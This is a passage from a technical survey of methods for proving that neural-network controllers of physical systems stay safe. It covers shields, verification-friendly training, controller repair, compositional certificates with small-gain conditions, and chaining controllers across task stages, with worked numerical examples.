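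In simulations with one obstacle, a filter designed for the worst case stayed 1.6 to 3 metres from the obstacle on average. The version that learned during the run stayed 0.16 to 0.36 metres away and never broke the safety distance. On the real quadrotor, flying in a wind of 7.6 metres per second, the learning version was too close to an obstacle 0.4% to 1.4% of the time, depending on how Pan and colleagues trained the network. The worst-case filter was too close 0.06% of the time, and older adaptive filters were too close 53% of the time.

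Pan and colleagues describe their method as guaranteeing safety with a stated probability, which refers to how often the margin covers the wind's true effect. In the real flights, it was meant to do so 90% of the time. A 150-second flight involves about 15,000 decisions, so the margin may be too small at many of them. Feng and colleagues' budget limits the probability that anything goes wrong in the whole run, which is much more useful for a safety claim.

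### Training a network that is easier to verify

Other designers still verify the finished network but train it so that the proof is more likely to succeed. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) replace each measurement in training with the set of all measurements within a given error of it. They pass this set through the network and compute an enclosure, a simple shape that contains every possible output. Training then rewards good actions at the centre of the enclosure and penalises its width.

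The penalty applies to the computed range, not just the true one, and two networks that compute the same function can have different computed ranges. For example, one network might compute −0.6·max(0, x) with a single neuron, while another uses two neurons to compute 5·max(0, x) − 5.6·max(0, x). For x between −1 and 1, both outputs lie between −0.6 and 0. The linear enclosure that Wendl and colleagues use gives −0.6 to 0.3 for the first network but −3.1 to 2.8 for the second, because it treats the approximation errors of the two neurons as independent. Set-based training favors the first network because its computed range is narrower, a difference that ordinary training does not take into account.

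Set-trained networks were much easier to verify. On a task where an agent steers around an obstacle, two of four verification tools failed to prove that a standard network stays safe for a limited period, and the other two took 130 and 423 seconds. All four succeeded on the set-trained network, and the same two took 21 and 2 seconds. Across their benchmarks, Wendl and colleagues could verify set-trained agents with measurement errors up to nine times larger.

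They also compared this method with the more common practice of training against simulated attacks, which search for the measurement error that does the most harm. Networks trained this way resisted the attacks used in training, but their proved worst-case performance was no better than that of ordinary networks.

Training took about 1.6 to 1.9 times as long with the faster version of the method and 4 to 5 times as long with the full version. The networks also became more cautious. One quadrotor, whose network was trained with the faster version, climbed to its target height more slowly. The training doesn't prove that the bound holds, so if verification still fails, the designer has no guarantee, only a network that is probably less sensitive to errors.

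### Repairing a controller that failed

Retraining a controller that fails verification can introduce new faults in states that were safe before. Kresse and colleagues instead change only the actions that cause the failure. They can do this because their controllers divide the state space into a finite number of cells and assign one fixed action to each.

The method computes the reachable states step by step. If a set of states can reach a bad state in the next step, it looks for a different action that avoids this. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action there that leaves a safe way to continue. It keeps going back until it finds one or reaches the starting states. It also records the states from which it has shown that no choice of actions avoids a bad state, so it doesn't examine them again.

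Repairs can conflict, since two problems may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver looks for actions that fix all the problems and stay close to the original controller. Verification then resumes from the earliest step that the change could affect. The method returns a controller only if verification succeeds, and otherwise returns "unknown".

For the car that had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs but failed verification, the repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells. Of the 1,453 searches for a safe continuation, 95 had to go more than one step ahead. One controller for a spacecraft docking task was unsafe in about a quarter of its test runs. Repairing it changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total, and slightly raised its average reward. The repair and proof took about an hour.

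The cruise control needed larger changes. Given only the definition of a collision, the method repaired and verified all five controllers in about 19 seconds each, changing about 13% of the cells. When it was also given the exact set of hopeless states, it took 2 seconds per controller and changed 8% of the cells. Fine-tuning the same controllers on their failures, with that set supplied, also led to a proof but altered 97% of their behaviour.

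The reachability computation can produce an invariant, so this method, unlike a shield, doesn't need one in advance. But it works only for controllers with a finite set of cells, and the search takes a lot of computation when the effects of a mistake appear many steps later. Kresse and colleagues tested it only on systems with few state variables.

### Choosing a method

If the network is small enough to verify and won't change after deployment, verification should come first, because a network that passes needs no extra component at run time and loses no performance. Set-based training makes a network more likely to pass, if the designer can accept a more cautious controller. If the violations are confined to small regions and the plant has few variables, repair should come next. A backup controller for those regions also works, such as the brake that Teuber and colleagues proposed for very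 small gaps.

A shield or filter makes more sense if the network is too large to verify or continues to learn in use. If the shield or filter often overrides the network, the designer should train the network with the constraint in place. If it is conservative mainly because the plant is uncertain, adaptive bounds can help, provided a small, stated probability of failure is acceptable.

Before choosing any of these run-time methods, the designer should prove that the real actuators can produce a safe action in every state of the invariant. If that proof fails, the designer can choose a smaller invariant or better hardware.

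## Combining components that act on each other

The proofs so far each cover one controller and treat everything outside it as a disturbance with stated limits. This is fine for wind, which doesn't react to the car, but it is less obviously valid when the disturbance comes from another controlled machine. Two drones flying close together push each other with their downwash, so the proof for each drone depends on the assumption that the other stays within its limits, and that assumption must also be proved.

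### When the dependence runs one way

Sometimes one component relies on another but not the other way round. Dardik and Kang give a rule for this case. Suppose component 1 guarantees a statement R without assuming anything, and component 2 needs R in order to guarantee the safety property G. A local inductive invariant for component 2 is a set I₂ that meets three conditions:

1. Every starting state of component 2 that satisfies R is in I₂.
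2. If the state is in I₂, and R holds both before and after a step, then the step leads back into I₂.
3. Every state in I₂ satisfies G.

Component 1 has a local invariant I₁ of the same kind, with R as its guarantee and no assumption.

The two sets together form an inductive invariant of the whole system. At the start, component 1 is in I₁, so R holds, and therefore component 2 is in I₂. Suppose both are in their sets and the system takes a step. Component 1 stays in I₁ without any assumption about component 2, so R holds before and after the step, which is the condition for component 2 to stay in I₂. Longer chains work the same way, with the proof for each later component using the guarantee of the one before it.

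Dardik and Kang developed the rule for distributed protocols. One of their two case studies is two-phase commit, in which a coordinator makes sure that several databases either all save a transaction or all abandon it. The databases can guarantee that none saves a transaction another abandons only if the coordinator meets two requirements, which make up R: it sends "commit" only after every database has reported that it is ready, and it never sends both "commit" and "abort". The components share no variables, so R refers to the messages they exchange and whether each has occurred at least once.

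Endive, a program that searches for inductive invariants, took 34.8 seconds on the whole protocol. After Dardik and Kang split the protocol into three components, the slowest search took 30.4 seconds. This small gain depends on running the searches in parallel, since the two slowest add up to 46 seconds.

The benefit of splitting is clearer in the other case study, a protocol that MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent. Endive failed to find an invariant for the whole protocol, so the researchers wrote one by hand, and its machine-checked proof took 1,686 steps. The proofs for the three components took 61, 123 and 188 steps, or 372 in total. Splitting made each clause easier to prove because fewer parts of the system could disturb it. The total number of clauses barely changed, with 18 across the local invariants and 17 in the global one. Endive found only the smallest local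 invariant by itself, and people chose the components and wrote all the linking statements.

In a protocol, the coordinator either meets its guarantee or violates it. Physical components influence each other to varying degrees, usually in both directions, so we must also ask whether they may rely on each other's guarantees and how strong the influence may be.

### When each component relies on the other

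Mutual reliance is sound if each component assumes only what the other has done up to now. Let I₁ and I₂ be sets of states for two components, and suppose that:

1. Component 1 starts in I₁ and component 2 starts in I₂.
2. Whenever both components are in their sets, the next step leaves component 1 in I₁.
3. Whenever both components are in their sets, the next step leaves component 2 in I₂.

Then both stay in their sets forever. If one of them ever left, both would have been in their sets just before the first exit, and the second or third condition rules out leaving from there. The crosswind car's position and network output depended on each other in this way.

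The argument fails if each component assumes what the other does in the same instant, because neither assumption then rests on an earlier fact. Suppose two controllers exchange proposals within a single step, and each sets its output equal to the other's. Each then guarantees that its output is at most 1 if the other's is. Yet both outputs can be 50 without violating either rule or either guarantee.

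A delay fixes this. If controller 2 instead copies controller 1's output from the previous step, each guarantee again depends on an earlier one, back to the first step, where someone has to check the initial value.

The rule for protocols lets the proof for component 2 assume R both before and after the step. This is sound because the proof for component 1 establishes R without assuming anything about component 2. If it also assumed component 2's guarantee after the same step, the reasoning would be circular. Dardik and Kang leave rules for mutual dependence to future work.

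### Two coupled controllers

Consider two plants, each with its own network:

next x₁ = 1.2x₁ + u₁ + 0.3x₂
next x₂ = 1.2x₂ + u₂ + 0.3x₁

Without control, each state would grow by a fifth per step even if its neighbour stayed at zero. We want both states to stay between −1 and 1. Suppose a verifier has proved that each network's output is within 0.2 of −0.7x for every x in that range. (The two-neuron network that we checked by hand meets this specification, and its error never exceeds 0.1.) Substituting the bound gives

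next x₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + an error of at most 0.2.

If x₁ and x₂ are both within 1 of zero now, the next x₁ is at most 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1 away from zero, and so is the next x₂. Each argument uses only the present values, so each can assume the other state's bound without circular reasoning, and both states stay within 1 of zero for all time. This proof does not require running a verifier on the two networks together.

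If the coupling is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the sum becomes 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.3, so the proof fails. We can still prove a weaker guarantee for each plant, that it stays within 1 if its neighbour stays within 0.5. But we can't combine the two guarantees, because each assumes that the neighbour stays within 0.5, and we have only shown that it stays within 1.

This pair can leave the safe range, so no valid proof can show that it always stays inside. Suppose both networks output −0.7x and both states start at 0.1. The next value of each is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.11, so both grow by a factor of 1.1 per step and pass 1 on the 25th step. A 20-step simulation would end before the failure. If both networks always output 0.2 more than −0.7x, which the specification allows, the pair leaves the range on the fifth step even when both states start at zero.

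The example also shows why contracts between physical components need numerical limits. With these ideal controllers, x₁ stays bounded forever if x₂ does, and x₂ stays bounded forever if x₁ does, but it is false that both stay bounded. Each plant's guarantee matches the other's assumption exactly, yet the reasoning fails because "bounded" specifies no limit. If a state exceeds a stated limit, there is a first step at which it does so, and the induction rules that step out. A state that grows without limit has no first step at which it stops being bounded, so the induction cannot rule out this growth.

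### The small-gain condition

The numbers 0.3 and 0.6 lie on either side of a threshold that we can calculate. Suppose

|next x₁| ≤ a₁|x₁| + c₁|x₂| + e₁
|next x₂| ≤ a₂|x₂| + c₂|x₁| + e₂

where a₁ and a₂ are less than 1. We look for limits r₁ and r₂ that both components can keep. Component 1 keeps its limit if a₁r₁ + c₁r₂ + e₁ ≤ r₁, which we can rearrange as

r₁ ≥ g₁r₂ + d₁, with g₁ = c₁/(1 − a₁) and d₁ = e₁/(1 − a₁).

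The number g₁ is a gain. If x₂ stays at some value for a long time, it can shift x₁ by up to g₁ times that value. Component 2 gives the matching condition r₂ ≥ g₂r₁ + d₂. Putting this into the condition for r₁ leads to

r₁(1 − g₁g₂) ≥ d₁ + g₁d₂.

If there are any errors at all, the right-hand side is positive, so suitable limits exist only if

g₁g₂ < 1.

If g₁g₂ < 1, the smallest limits that work are r₁ = (d₁ + g₁d₂)/(1 − g₁g₂) and the corresponding r₂. This requirement, called the small-gain condition, ensures that a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop, which multiplies it by g₁g₂. With a coupling of 0.3, both gains are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and their product is 0.36, so the condition holds. With a coupling of 0.6, both gains are 1.2 and their product is 1.44, so it fails.

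The limits grow quickly as the product approaches 1. The following table keeps the two plants identical and changes only the coupling.

| Coupling | Smallest limit on both states if the networks err by up to 0.2 | Largest network error that keeps both states within 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | none | 0 |

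At a coupling of 0.4, the small-gain condition still holds, but the limit of 2 is useless because the verifier proved the networks' bound only between −1 and 1. The limits it gives must also fit inside the region that the network proofs cover.

A chain in which each component affects only the next has no loop, so it always meets the condition, but its bounds can still grow along the chain. Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies*, borrow an example in which every component settles at twice the value of the one before it. If the first settles at 1, the second settles at 2, the third at 4 and the 21st at over a million. An infinite chain of this kind is therefore unbounded. Any finite one is bounded, but its values can still be too large in practice.

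### One certificate from many

Larger networks need a systematic way to turn local certificates into a global one. Each subsystem gets its own function, often called a sub-barrier, which may rise by an amount that depends on neighbouring subsystems. There are two common ways to combine these functions.

One way to combine the components' certificates is to take their maximum. For the pair with a coupling of 0.3, the function max(|x₁|, |x₂|) − 1 is a barrier certificate in the ordinary sense. It is zero or negative exactly when both states are within their limits, so it protects each component individually. If the limits differ, we first divide each state by its own limit.

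The other is to add. This sometimes succeeds when the maximum can't, because it can take account of the direction in which components push each other. Suppose the coupling is 0.6 but with opposite signs, so that x₂ pushes x₁ up while x₁ pushes x₂ down. Leaving out the network errors, we have

next x₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.6x₂
next x₂ = 0.5x₂ − 0.6x₁

The small-gain condition still fails, because it looks only at the sizes of the couplings, and no pair of separate limits can work. But if we square both lines and add them, the terms 0.6x₁x₂ and −0.6x₁x₂ cancel, which leaves

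(next x₁)² + (next x₂)² = 0.61(x₁² + x₂²).

Without network errors, each step shrinks the distance from the origin to 78% of its previous value. If each network errs by at most 0.1, the errors add at most 0.142 to that distance, so a state in the disc of radius 1 moves to a distance of at most 0.781 + 0.142 = 0.923. The disc is therefore an inductive invariant. It also lies inside the range where the networks' bounds hold, so the proof is complete.

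Functions like x₁² and x₂² are called storage functions, by analogy with stored energy. Each may rise by at most a supply, an expression in the component's own state and its input, and the global proof checks the supplies together. Zaker and colleagues note that this approach recovers the small-gain condition for some supplies. When the couplings have opposite signs, it can also work for networks of any size, which small-gain reasoning generally can't.

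This also explains much of why strong coupling makes bounds loose. A local proof usually has to assume that the neighbours push in the worst direction at every moment. This assumption loosens the bound only slightly when the coupling is weak, but when it is strong, the assumption can rule out a proof even though the system is safe, as in the example with opposite signs.

However, adding has the serious drawback that a bound on the sum doesn't keep each state within its own limit. In the earlier example with a coupling of 0.3, if the networks' bounds held everywhere, a sum |x₁| + |x₂| that started at 2 or less would never exceed 2, because 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 = 2. But this bound allows x₁ = 1.8 and x₂ = 0.2. It guarantees only that the two states are never both beyond 1.

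### Certificates for thousands of subsystems

Akbarzadeh, Samari and colleagues (2025), in *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks*, use addition for networks of up to 2,000 subsystems. They don't know the equations of the subsystems and work from measurements instead. For each subsystem i, they compute a local controller and a quadratic function Bᵢ such that

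rate of Bᵢ ≤ −εᵢBᵢ + ρᵢ × (sum of the squares of the neighbours' states).

Here εᵢ is the rate at which the subsystem recovers by itself, and ρᵢ measures how strongly the neighbours can disturb it. They also require Bᵢ to be at least φᵢ times the square of the subsystem's own state. This allows them to replace each neighbour's squared state with Bⱼ/φⱼ. When they add up all the inequalities, each Bⱼ appears once with −εⱼ and once with ρᵢ/φⱼ for every subsystem i that it disturbs. The total falls if, for every j,

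εⱼ > sum of ρᵢ/φⱼ over all the subsystems i that j disturbs.

In other words, each subsystem must recover faster than it raises the functions of all its neighbours combined. For two subsystems, this is stronger than the small-gain condition, because a plain sum weights both subsystems equally.

Zaker and colleagues go further and allow infinitely many subsystems with unknown connections, in order to cover networks whose size has no fixed upper limit, such as traffic that vehicles keep joining and leaving. They sum the storage functions with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that the total stays finite.

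| Study | Network | Subsystems | Samples per subsystem | Seconds per subsystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbarzadeh and colleagues | Lorenz systems (a standard chaotic model), all connected | 1,000 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Akbarzadeh and colleagues | Lorenz systems in a ring | 2,000 | 13 | 7.3 |
| Akbarzadeh and colleagues | Spacecraft in a line | 2,000 | 14 | 7.9 |
| Akbarzadeh and colleagues | Duffing oscillators (springs with a nonlinear force) in a ring | 2,000 | 20 | 3.9 |
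| Akbarzadeh and colleagues | Five kinds of subsystem in a line | 900 | 20 | 3.1 |
| Zaker and colleagues | Rooms with coolers | infinite | 12,000 | 0.07 |
| Zaker and colleagues | Vehicles | infinite | 18,816 | 0.10 |

The times are for one subsystem. If all the subsystems are identical, one computation can cover the whole network, which is why an infinite network takes a tenth of a second. If all 2,000 Lorenz systems in the ring were different, running the computations one after another would take about four hours. That is still far better than treating the ring as a single system with 6,000 state variables.

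The number of samples each study needs depends on what it assumes. Akbarzadeh and colleagues assume that the dynamics are polynomials of a known maximum degree, that they know the strength of every connection, and that the measurement noise has a known limit. A few samples are then enough to narrow down the unknown coefficients. Zaker and colleagues assume only that the dynamics don't change too abruptly from one state to the next, so their samples have to cover the whole region densely.

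Their proof also needs a number for how abruptly things can change between samples, which they estimate from data. The estimate is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples, so the certificate rests on an unproven assumption. This hardly matters in their two examples, because the condition on the dynamics would fail only if the true value were more than 50 times the estimate.

A more important limitation is that both theorems define an unsafe state of the network as one in which every subsystem is in its own unsafe set. In the example of 1,000 connected Lorenz systems, each system's Bᵢ is at most 478.71 at the start and at least 490.16 in any unsafe state. The sum of these values starts at no more than 478,710 and never rises. But the sum would also be below 478,710 if 976 of the systems were at 490.16 and the other 24 at zero, so the theorem doesn't exclude a network in which nearly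 all the subsystems are unsafe.

The local inequalities imply more than the theorem states. In this network, every subsystem is identical and receives exactly as much disturbance as it causes, so the condition that makes the sum fall also makes the largest of the 1,000 values fall. If every value starts at or below 478.71, every value stays at or below it, and each subsystem is safe individually. Networks in which some subsystems receive much more disturbance than they cause need a separate check that each subsystem is safe.

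Something similar is true of the rooms. They start between 10 and 11 degrees and must not reach 12. From the published numbers one can work out that, whatever the neighbouring rooms do within their allowed range, a room's storage function obeys

next B ≤ 0.1B + 116.2.

Rooms start with B ≤ 150, so their next value is at most 131.2, and rooms that are too warm have B ≥ 200. Each room here is therefore safe by itself, whatever its neighbours' temperatures, which is why the proof doesn't depend on how the rooms are connected. It treats neighbours as a bounded disturbance, as the earlier proofs treated wind. It also assumes from the outset that no temperature ever leaves the range from 10 to 13 degrees. The infinite network is thus an easier case than it sounds, and components that rely on their neighbours to stay safe would fail this test.

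The couplings in the larger study are weak too. In the fully connected Lorenz network, each connection has a strength of 0.00002, while the coefficients inside each system are as large as 28. Akbarzadeh and colleagues say that they used fewer subsystems in fully connected networks because the condition is more restrictive for them. Their conditions also set no limit on the control inputs, and one spacecraft controller multiplies a state variable by more than 18,000. Such strong local control makes the disturbance from neighbours small by comparison, but real actuators may not be able to deliver it.

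### Neural controllers and monotone parts

The controllers in those networks are polynomials, or the network has no separate controller at all. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train neural networks to control groups of robots and vehicles that must avoid unsafe states and reach a goal. Each agent i has a barrier function hᵢ, which is positive inside its safe set (the opposite sign to B). The function depends on the agent's own state and on those of a limited number of neighbours within sensing range, and the neighbours can change as the agents move. The condition is

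rate of hᵢ ≥ μᵢᵢhᵢ + the sum of μᵢⱼhⱼ over the current neighbours j,

where the numbers μᵢⱼ for neighbours are never negative. When an agent reaches the edge of its safe set, hᵢ is 0. As long as its neighbours are safe, all the remaining terms on the right are zero or positive, so hᵢ can't fall any further. This is mutual reliance in continuous time. The result is a separate guarantee for every agent, which is stronger than a guarantee about a sum.

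Safety here requires no small-gain condition, because each agent's controller must meet its safety condition for every state its neighbours could be in. Reaching the goal does require one, because each agent's Lyapunov function may rise with those of its neighbours. The matrix of these influences must ensure that the whole group settles. For two agents, if the functions decay at rates a₁ and a₂ and the neighbour's influence raises them at rates c₁ and c₂, the small-gain condition is c₁c₂ < a₁a₂.

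Zhou and colleagues train the controllers and certificates together and use a network verifier to find counterexamples for further training. Each check involves only one agent and its neighbours, however large the group is. They can also reuse the controllers and certificates of a small group in a larger one if every agent's surroundings have the same structure.

Monotonicity, which made very large single systems tractable, helps here as well. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) requires only the subsystems to be monotone, not the network. Many systems that aren't monotone as a whole meet this condition. For example, more foxes mean fewer rabbits, so a model of both isn't monotone. But we can use the negative of the number of foxes as the input to the rabbit subsystem. Raising that input raises the number of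 rabbits, so the subsystem is monotone, and the minus sign moves into the description of the connections. This works whenever the effect of one variable on another never changes sign.

Alavi and colleagues check only the corners of boxes, as in the method for single monotone systems, so they don't have to estimate how abruptly the dynamics change. The boxes partition both a subsystem's states and the inputs it receives from other subsystems, and each check allows for the smallest supply possible in its boxes. They then check a matrix inequality to show that the local certificates combine. Unlike Zaker and colleagues, they need to know how the subsystems are connected. They again count the network as unsafe only when every subsystem is unsafe at once, so a guarantee that each subsystem is safe needs a separate proof.

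### Searching for the contracts

Local limits can fail to combine simply because they were bad guesses. Suppose the second of our two plants affects the first with a strength of 0.6, and the first affects the second with a strength of 0.1. The gains are 1.2 and 0.2, so their product is only 0.24. If the networks err by at most 0.1, a limit of 1 on both states still fails, because the first plant's state can reach 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.2.

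Instead of guessing again, we can treat the limits as unknowns:

0.5r₁ + 0.6r₂ + 0.1 ≤ r₁
0.5r₂ + 0.1r₁ + 0.1 ≤ r₂

These inequalities are linear, so standard software can solve them even for thousands of components. One solution is r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0.5. The first plant is sensitive to the second, so the second has to keep to a tighter limit than its own safety requires. It can do so because the first plant hardly affects it.

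Before retraining the networks, the engineer can use the same calculation to find how accurate they need to be. If we make the tolerance e an unknown too, and solve for the largest value that keeps both states within 1, we get about 0.17. Networks with a proved error of 0.2 therefore don't suffice for this pair.

The search is harder for protocols because their contracts are logical formulas instead of numbers. Dardik and Kang trace automatic methods for systems with finitely many states to work by Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu in 2003. These methods don't generally extend to protocols that must work for any number of participants, so people still wrote the linking statements for MongoDB.

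When local certificates come from optimization or training, the search can be directed toward certificates that combine. Zaker and colleagues minimize the supply while computing each storage function, because a large supply makes the global condition fail. Under further assumptions about the network's structure, Alavi and colleagues can add the global condition to each subsystem's training loss. Zero loss then proves the whole network safe without a separate global check.

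By contrast, Akbarzadeh and colleagues compute the local certificates before testing the global condition. If the test fails, their procedure collects more data and starts again. More data can help if uncertainty about the dynamics made the local bounds loose, but not if the plants actually amplify each other. In that case, the engineer has to weaken the coupling or find controllers that recover faster.

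## Combining controllers that take over from one another

Many tasks come in stages. A car drives along a straight and then turns a corner, and a spacecraft crosses open space before it docks. Designers often train a separate controller for each stage, because a controller for a short task is easier to train and verify. Only one controller acts at a time, so they can't interfere with each other the way components running together can. But each controller starts from the state where the previous one stopped, and its proof may not cover that state.

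### The handover condition

A sequence of individually safe stages is safe if each stage can end only in states that the next stage's safety proof covers. The proof is an induction like the earlier ones, but over whole stages instead of single steps, so it works for any number of stages.

Checking only that the two sets overlap is not enough. Suppose a number x must stay between 0 and 10. Controller 1 moves x halfway towards 3 each step, so x stays between 0 and 6 if it starts there. Controller 2 aims for 7 but moves x twice as far as it should, so x becomes 14 − x. It keeps x between 4 and 10 if x starts there, because it sends 4 to 10 and 10 to 4. Both intervals contain only safe states, and they overlap between 4 and 6.

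If controller 1 runs until x has settled at 3 and controller 2 then takes over, controller 2 sends x from 3 to 11, which is unsafe. Both proofs are correct, but the proof for controller 2 does not cover x = 3. If controller 1 aimed for 5 instead, every x in its interval would be between 4.375 and 5.125 after three steps, and switching then would be safe.

### Driving a track segment by segment

In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to a model of the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car. The controller steers using 21 laser distance readings and isn't told the car's position, heading or speed. The researchers wanted a guarantee for every track built from five kinds of segment: straights, 90-degree left and right turns, and 120-degree left and right turns.

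Each kind of segment has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. The proof has two parts:

1. From every state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
2. Every exit region lies inside the entry region of every segment that can follow.

The order of the segments isn't known in advance, so the second part has to hold for every pair. By induction, the car then completes any finite sequence of segments, and nobody has to analyse a whole track.

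Ivanov and colleagues trained one network for 90-degree right turns and another for 120-degree ones. They mirrored these for left turns and used the 90-degree network on straights. They trained the 90-degree network to return the car to the middle of the lane, so that it would leave the turn in a state from which it could start the next segment. This was harder after the 120-degree turns.

To find the regions, they simulated runs from random states in candidate boxes. If a run ended outside the box it should have reached, they enlarged that box just enough to include the end state. The search failed if a box had to include a state that led to a crash. They then verified each segment with Verisig, a tool that computes the reachable states over a limited time. They had to change the training rewards and repeat the process three or four times before the verification succeeded.

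The car also has to recognise which segment it is in. Six networks, each with two layers of 32 neurons, do this, and they are sometimes wrong. The lasers reach only 5 metres, so a sharp turn can look like a straight until the car gets closer. The proof for each segment therefore covers the complete controller, including runs in which it temporarily uses the wrong driving network.

Straights can have any length above a minimum, so they need a separate induction. The car tends to drift out of a candidate set and return a few steps later, so a one-step check would fail. The proof therefore covers several steps at a time, as in k-induction. It shows that the car reaches a set of offsets and headings, and that it then always returns to this set further along the track without leaving a slightly wider set in between.

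| Segment | Pieces to verify | Average hours per piece |
|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right turn | 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 90-degree left turn | 1,000 | 7.1 |
| 120-degree right turn | 1,000 | 12.2 |
| 120-degree left turn | 1,000 | 11.4 |
| Straight, reaching the set | 20 | 0.93 |
| Straight, returning to the set | 1 | 0.04 |

The turns add up to about 36,500 hours of computing, or 19 days on the 80-core machine if each piece occupied one core. Only about 5% of this time went to the networks, although the driving networks were the larger ones (two layers of 64 neurons according to the main text, 32 according to an appendix). Much of the work came from the laser readings, because the analysis has to split into cases whenever a ray might hit either of two walls. For a controller that receives the car's true state, each turn needed only 24 pieces, each taking less than five minutes.

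The handover also added a lot of computation. The controller acts ten times a second, so at 2.4 metres per second the car can travel 24 centimetres into a new segment before it responds. The entry region has to include this stretch. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored the delay, each turn needed 20 pieces instead of 1,000.

The guarantee covers only cars that enter within a narrow range of positions and headings, at exactly 2.4 metres per second, so a car that starts from rest isn't covered. The entry region found by the search is 8 centimetres wide on a track 1.5 metres wide, and it allows the heading to vary by only about a quarter of a degree to one side and a tenth of a degree to the other. The verified region was slightly larger. As an alternative, Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks, with up to 256 neurons per layer, to drive one whole track, but none safely completed a lap.

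### Chaining certificates towards a goal

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, studied a spacecraft that has to dock with another one while obeying a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. The model has four state variables, for position and velocity in a plane. The controller has two layers of 20 neurons. A second network, with two layers of 30, computes a certificate V that meets three conditions:

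- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1.00001 in every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the goal where V is at most 1, one step lowers V by at least 0.0000001.

V never rises above 1 on the way to the goal, so the spacecraft stays safe. The conditions also prove that the spacecraft arrives. V has a smallest possible value, so it can't keep falling by a fixed amount forever, and the fall can stop only at the goal. If V could fall by smaller and smaller amounts, it could go from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, and the spacecraft might never arrive. The proof gives only a very loose time limit, because a fall from 1 to 0 could take 10 million steps. In simulations with networks of various sizes, most controllers docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

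A single certificate worked only close to the goal. Mandal and colleagues made five attempts at each starting distance, with a limit of 12 hours. All five succeeded for starts within 2 metres of the goal along each axis, two succeeded for 3 metres, and none for 4. To get even these results, they fixed V by hand in the goal and in the unsafe region, so that the network didn't have to learn those values. Without this shortcut, only one of 25 attempts succeeded.

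To cover longer distances, they built a chain of controllers outwards from the goal. Once they had a certificate for starts within 3 metres, they used the set of states where its value is at most 1 as the goal of a second controller, which starts from up to 5 metres away. The handover condition then holds by construction, because a stage ends only when the spacecraft enters the set that the next certificate covers. A chain of five certificates covered starts within 11 metres and took a little over 9 hours to produce. All five attempts at the last certificate succeeded.

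Neither of these studies includes random disturbances. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) chains controllers in a system with random noise, so the proof for each stage gives only a probability of arriving safely. The certificate starts at 1 or less, is at least λ in unsafe states, and falls on average at every step, so the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. Each stage's guarantee holds from every state in which the previous stage can succeed, so the probabilities of successive stages multiply.

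In one test, an agent had to cross a building with nine rooms. When a single network controlled the whole trip, the agent sometimes hit the walls, and the researchers couldn't verify the network. They did verify a route made of three stages, but the guarantees were modest. For example, two verified stages that can follow each other had guaranteed success probabilities of 72.3% and 72.2%, which gives 52% for the pair. To guarantee 99% over ten stages, each stage would need 99.9%.

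Žikelić and colleagues therefore also improved the estimate for a single stage. The certificate can rise only a limited amount in one step, so reaching an unsafe state takes many steps, during which its average keeps shrinking. In an example with λ = 100, this raises the guarantee from 99% to 99.87%. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024), a planner chooses among policies for individual rooms using success probabilities estimated from simplified models with known error bounds.

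### Why a certificate may not survive a switch

A barrier condition depends on the plant's dynamics, which can differ between operating modes. Ahmad and Leahy (2026), in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads*, simulate a plant with two state variables and four modes, one for each quadrant of the plane. In their equations, half a unit to the left of the origin, the uncontrolled state drifts downwards at a rate of 0.55 just above the horizontal axis and upwards at the same rate just below it. A certificate that relies on the downward drift is valid above the axis but can fail as soon as the state crosses it.

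Switching controllers can also break safety when the plant doesn't change, if each controller's certificate covers a different requirement. In Ahmad and Leahy's simplest example, a point on a line has to stay between 0 and 1. Controller 1 has a certificate for staying above 0, and controller 2 has one for staying below 1. Starting from 0.5, controller 1 can move the point to 2.5 without violating its certificate, so the point leaves the permitted range before controller 2 takes over.

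The same thing happened in the four-mode system, where the state had to stay within three limits but each controller enforced only one. The state broke a limit in 78% of runs. Ahmad and Leahy also simulated a robot on changing terrain in 3,000 random layouts. With two limits, the fitted probability of a failure after each handover was 54%, which gives the robot about a 2% chance of getting through six phases safely. With five limits, the fitted probability of failure was 90%.

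Ahmad and Leahy's remedy is to give all the controllers the same certificate. It is a smooth approximation to the smallest of the individual safety margins, minus a small allowance, so it is positive only where every limit holds. Each controller can pursue its own target as long as the shared certificate never becomes negative, and every handover then satisfies the condition automatically. All 3,000 runs with this certificate were safe. When every limit was enforced as a separate constraint, only 58% of runs with five limits and six phases were safe, because the constraints sometimes left no permitted action. The theorem for the shared certificate assumes that a permitted action always exists, which they monitored in simulation but didn't prove. Their controllers are also optimization-based filters, not trained networks.

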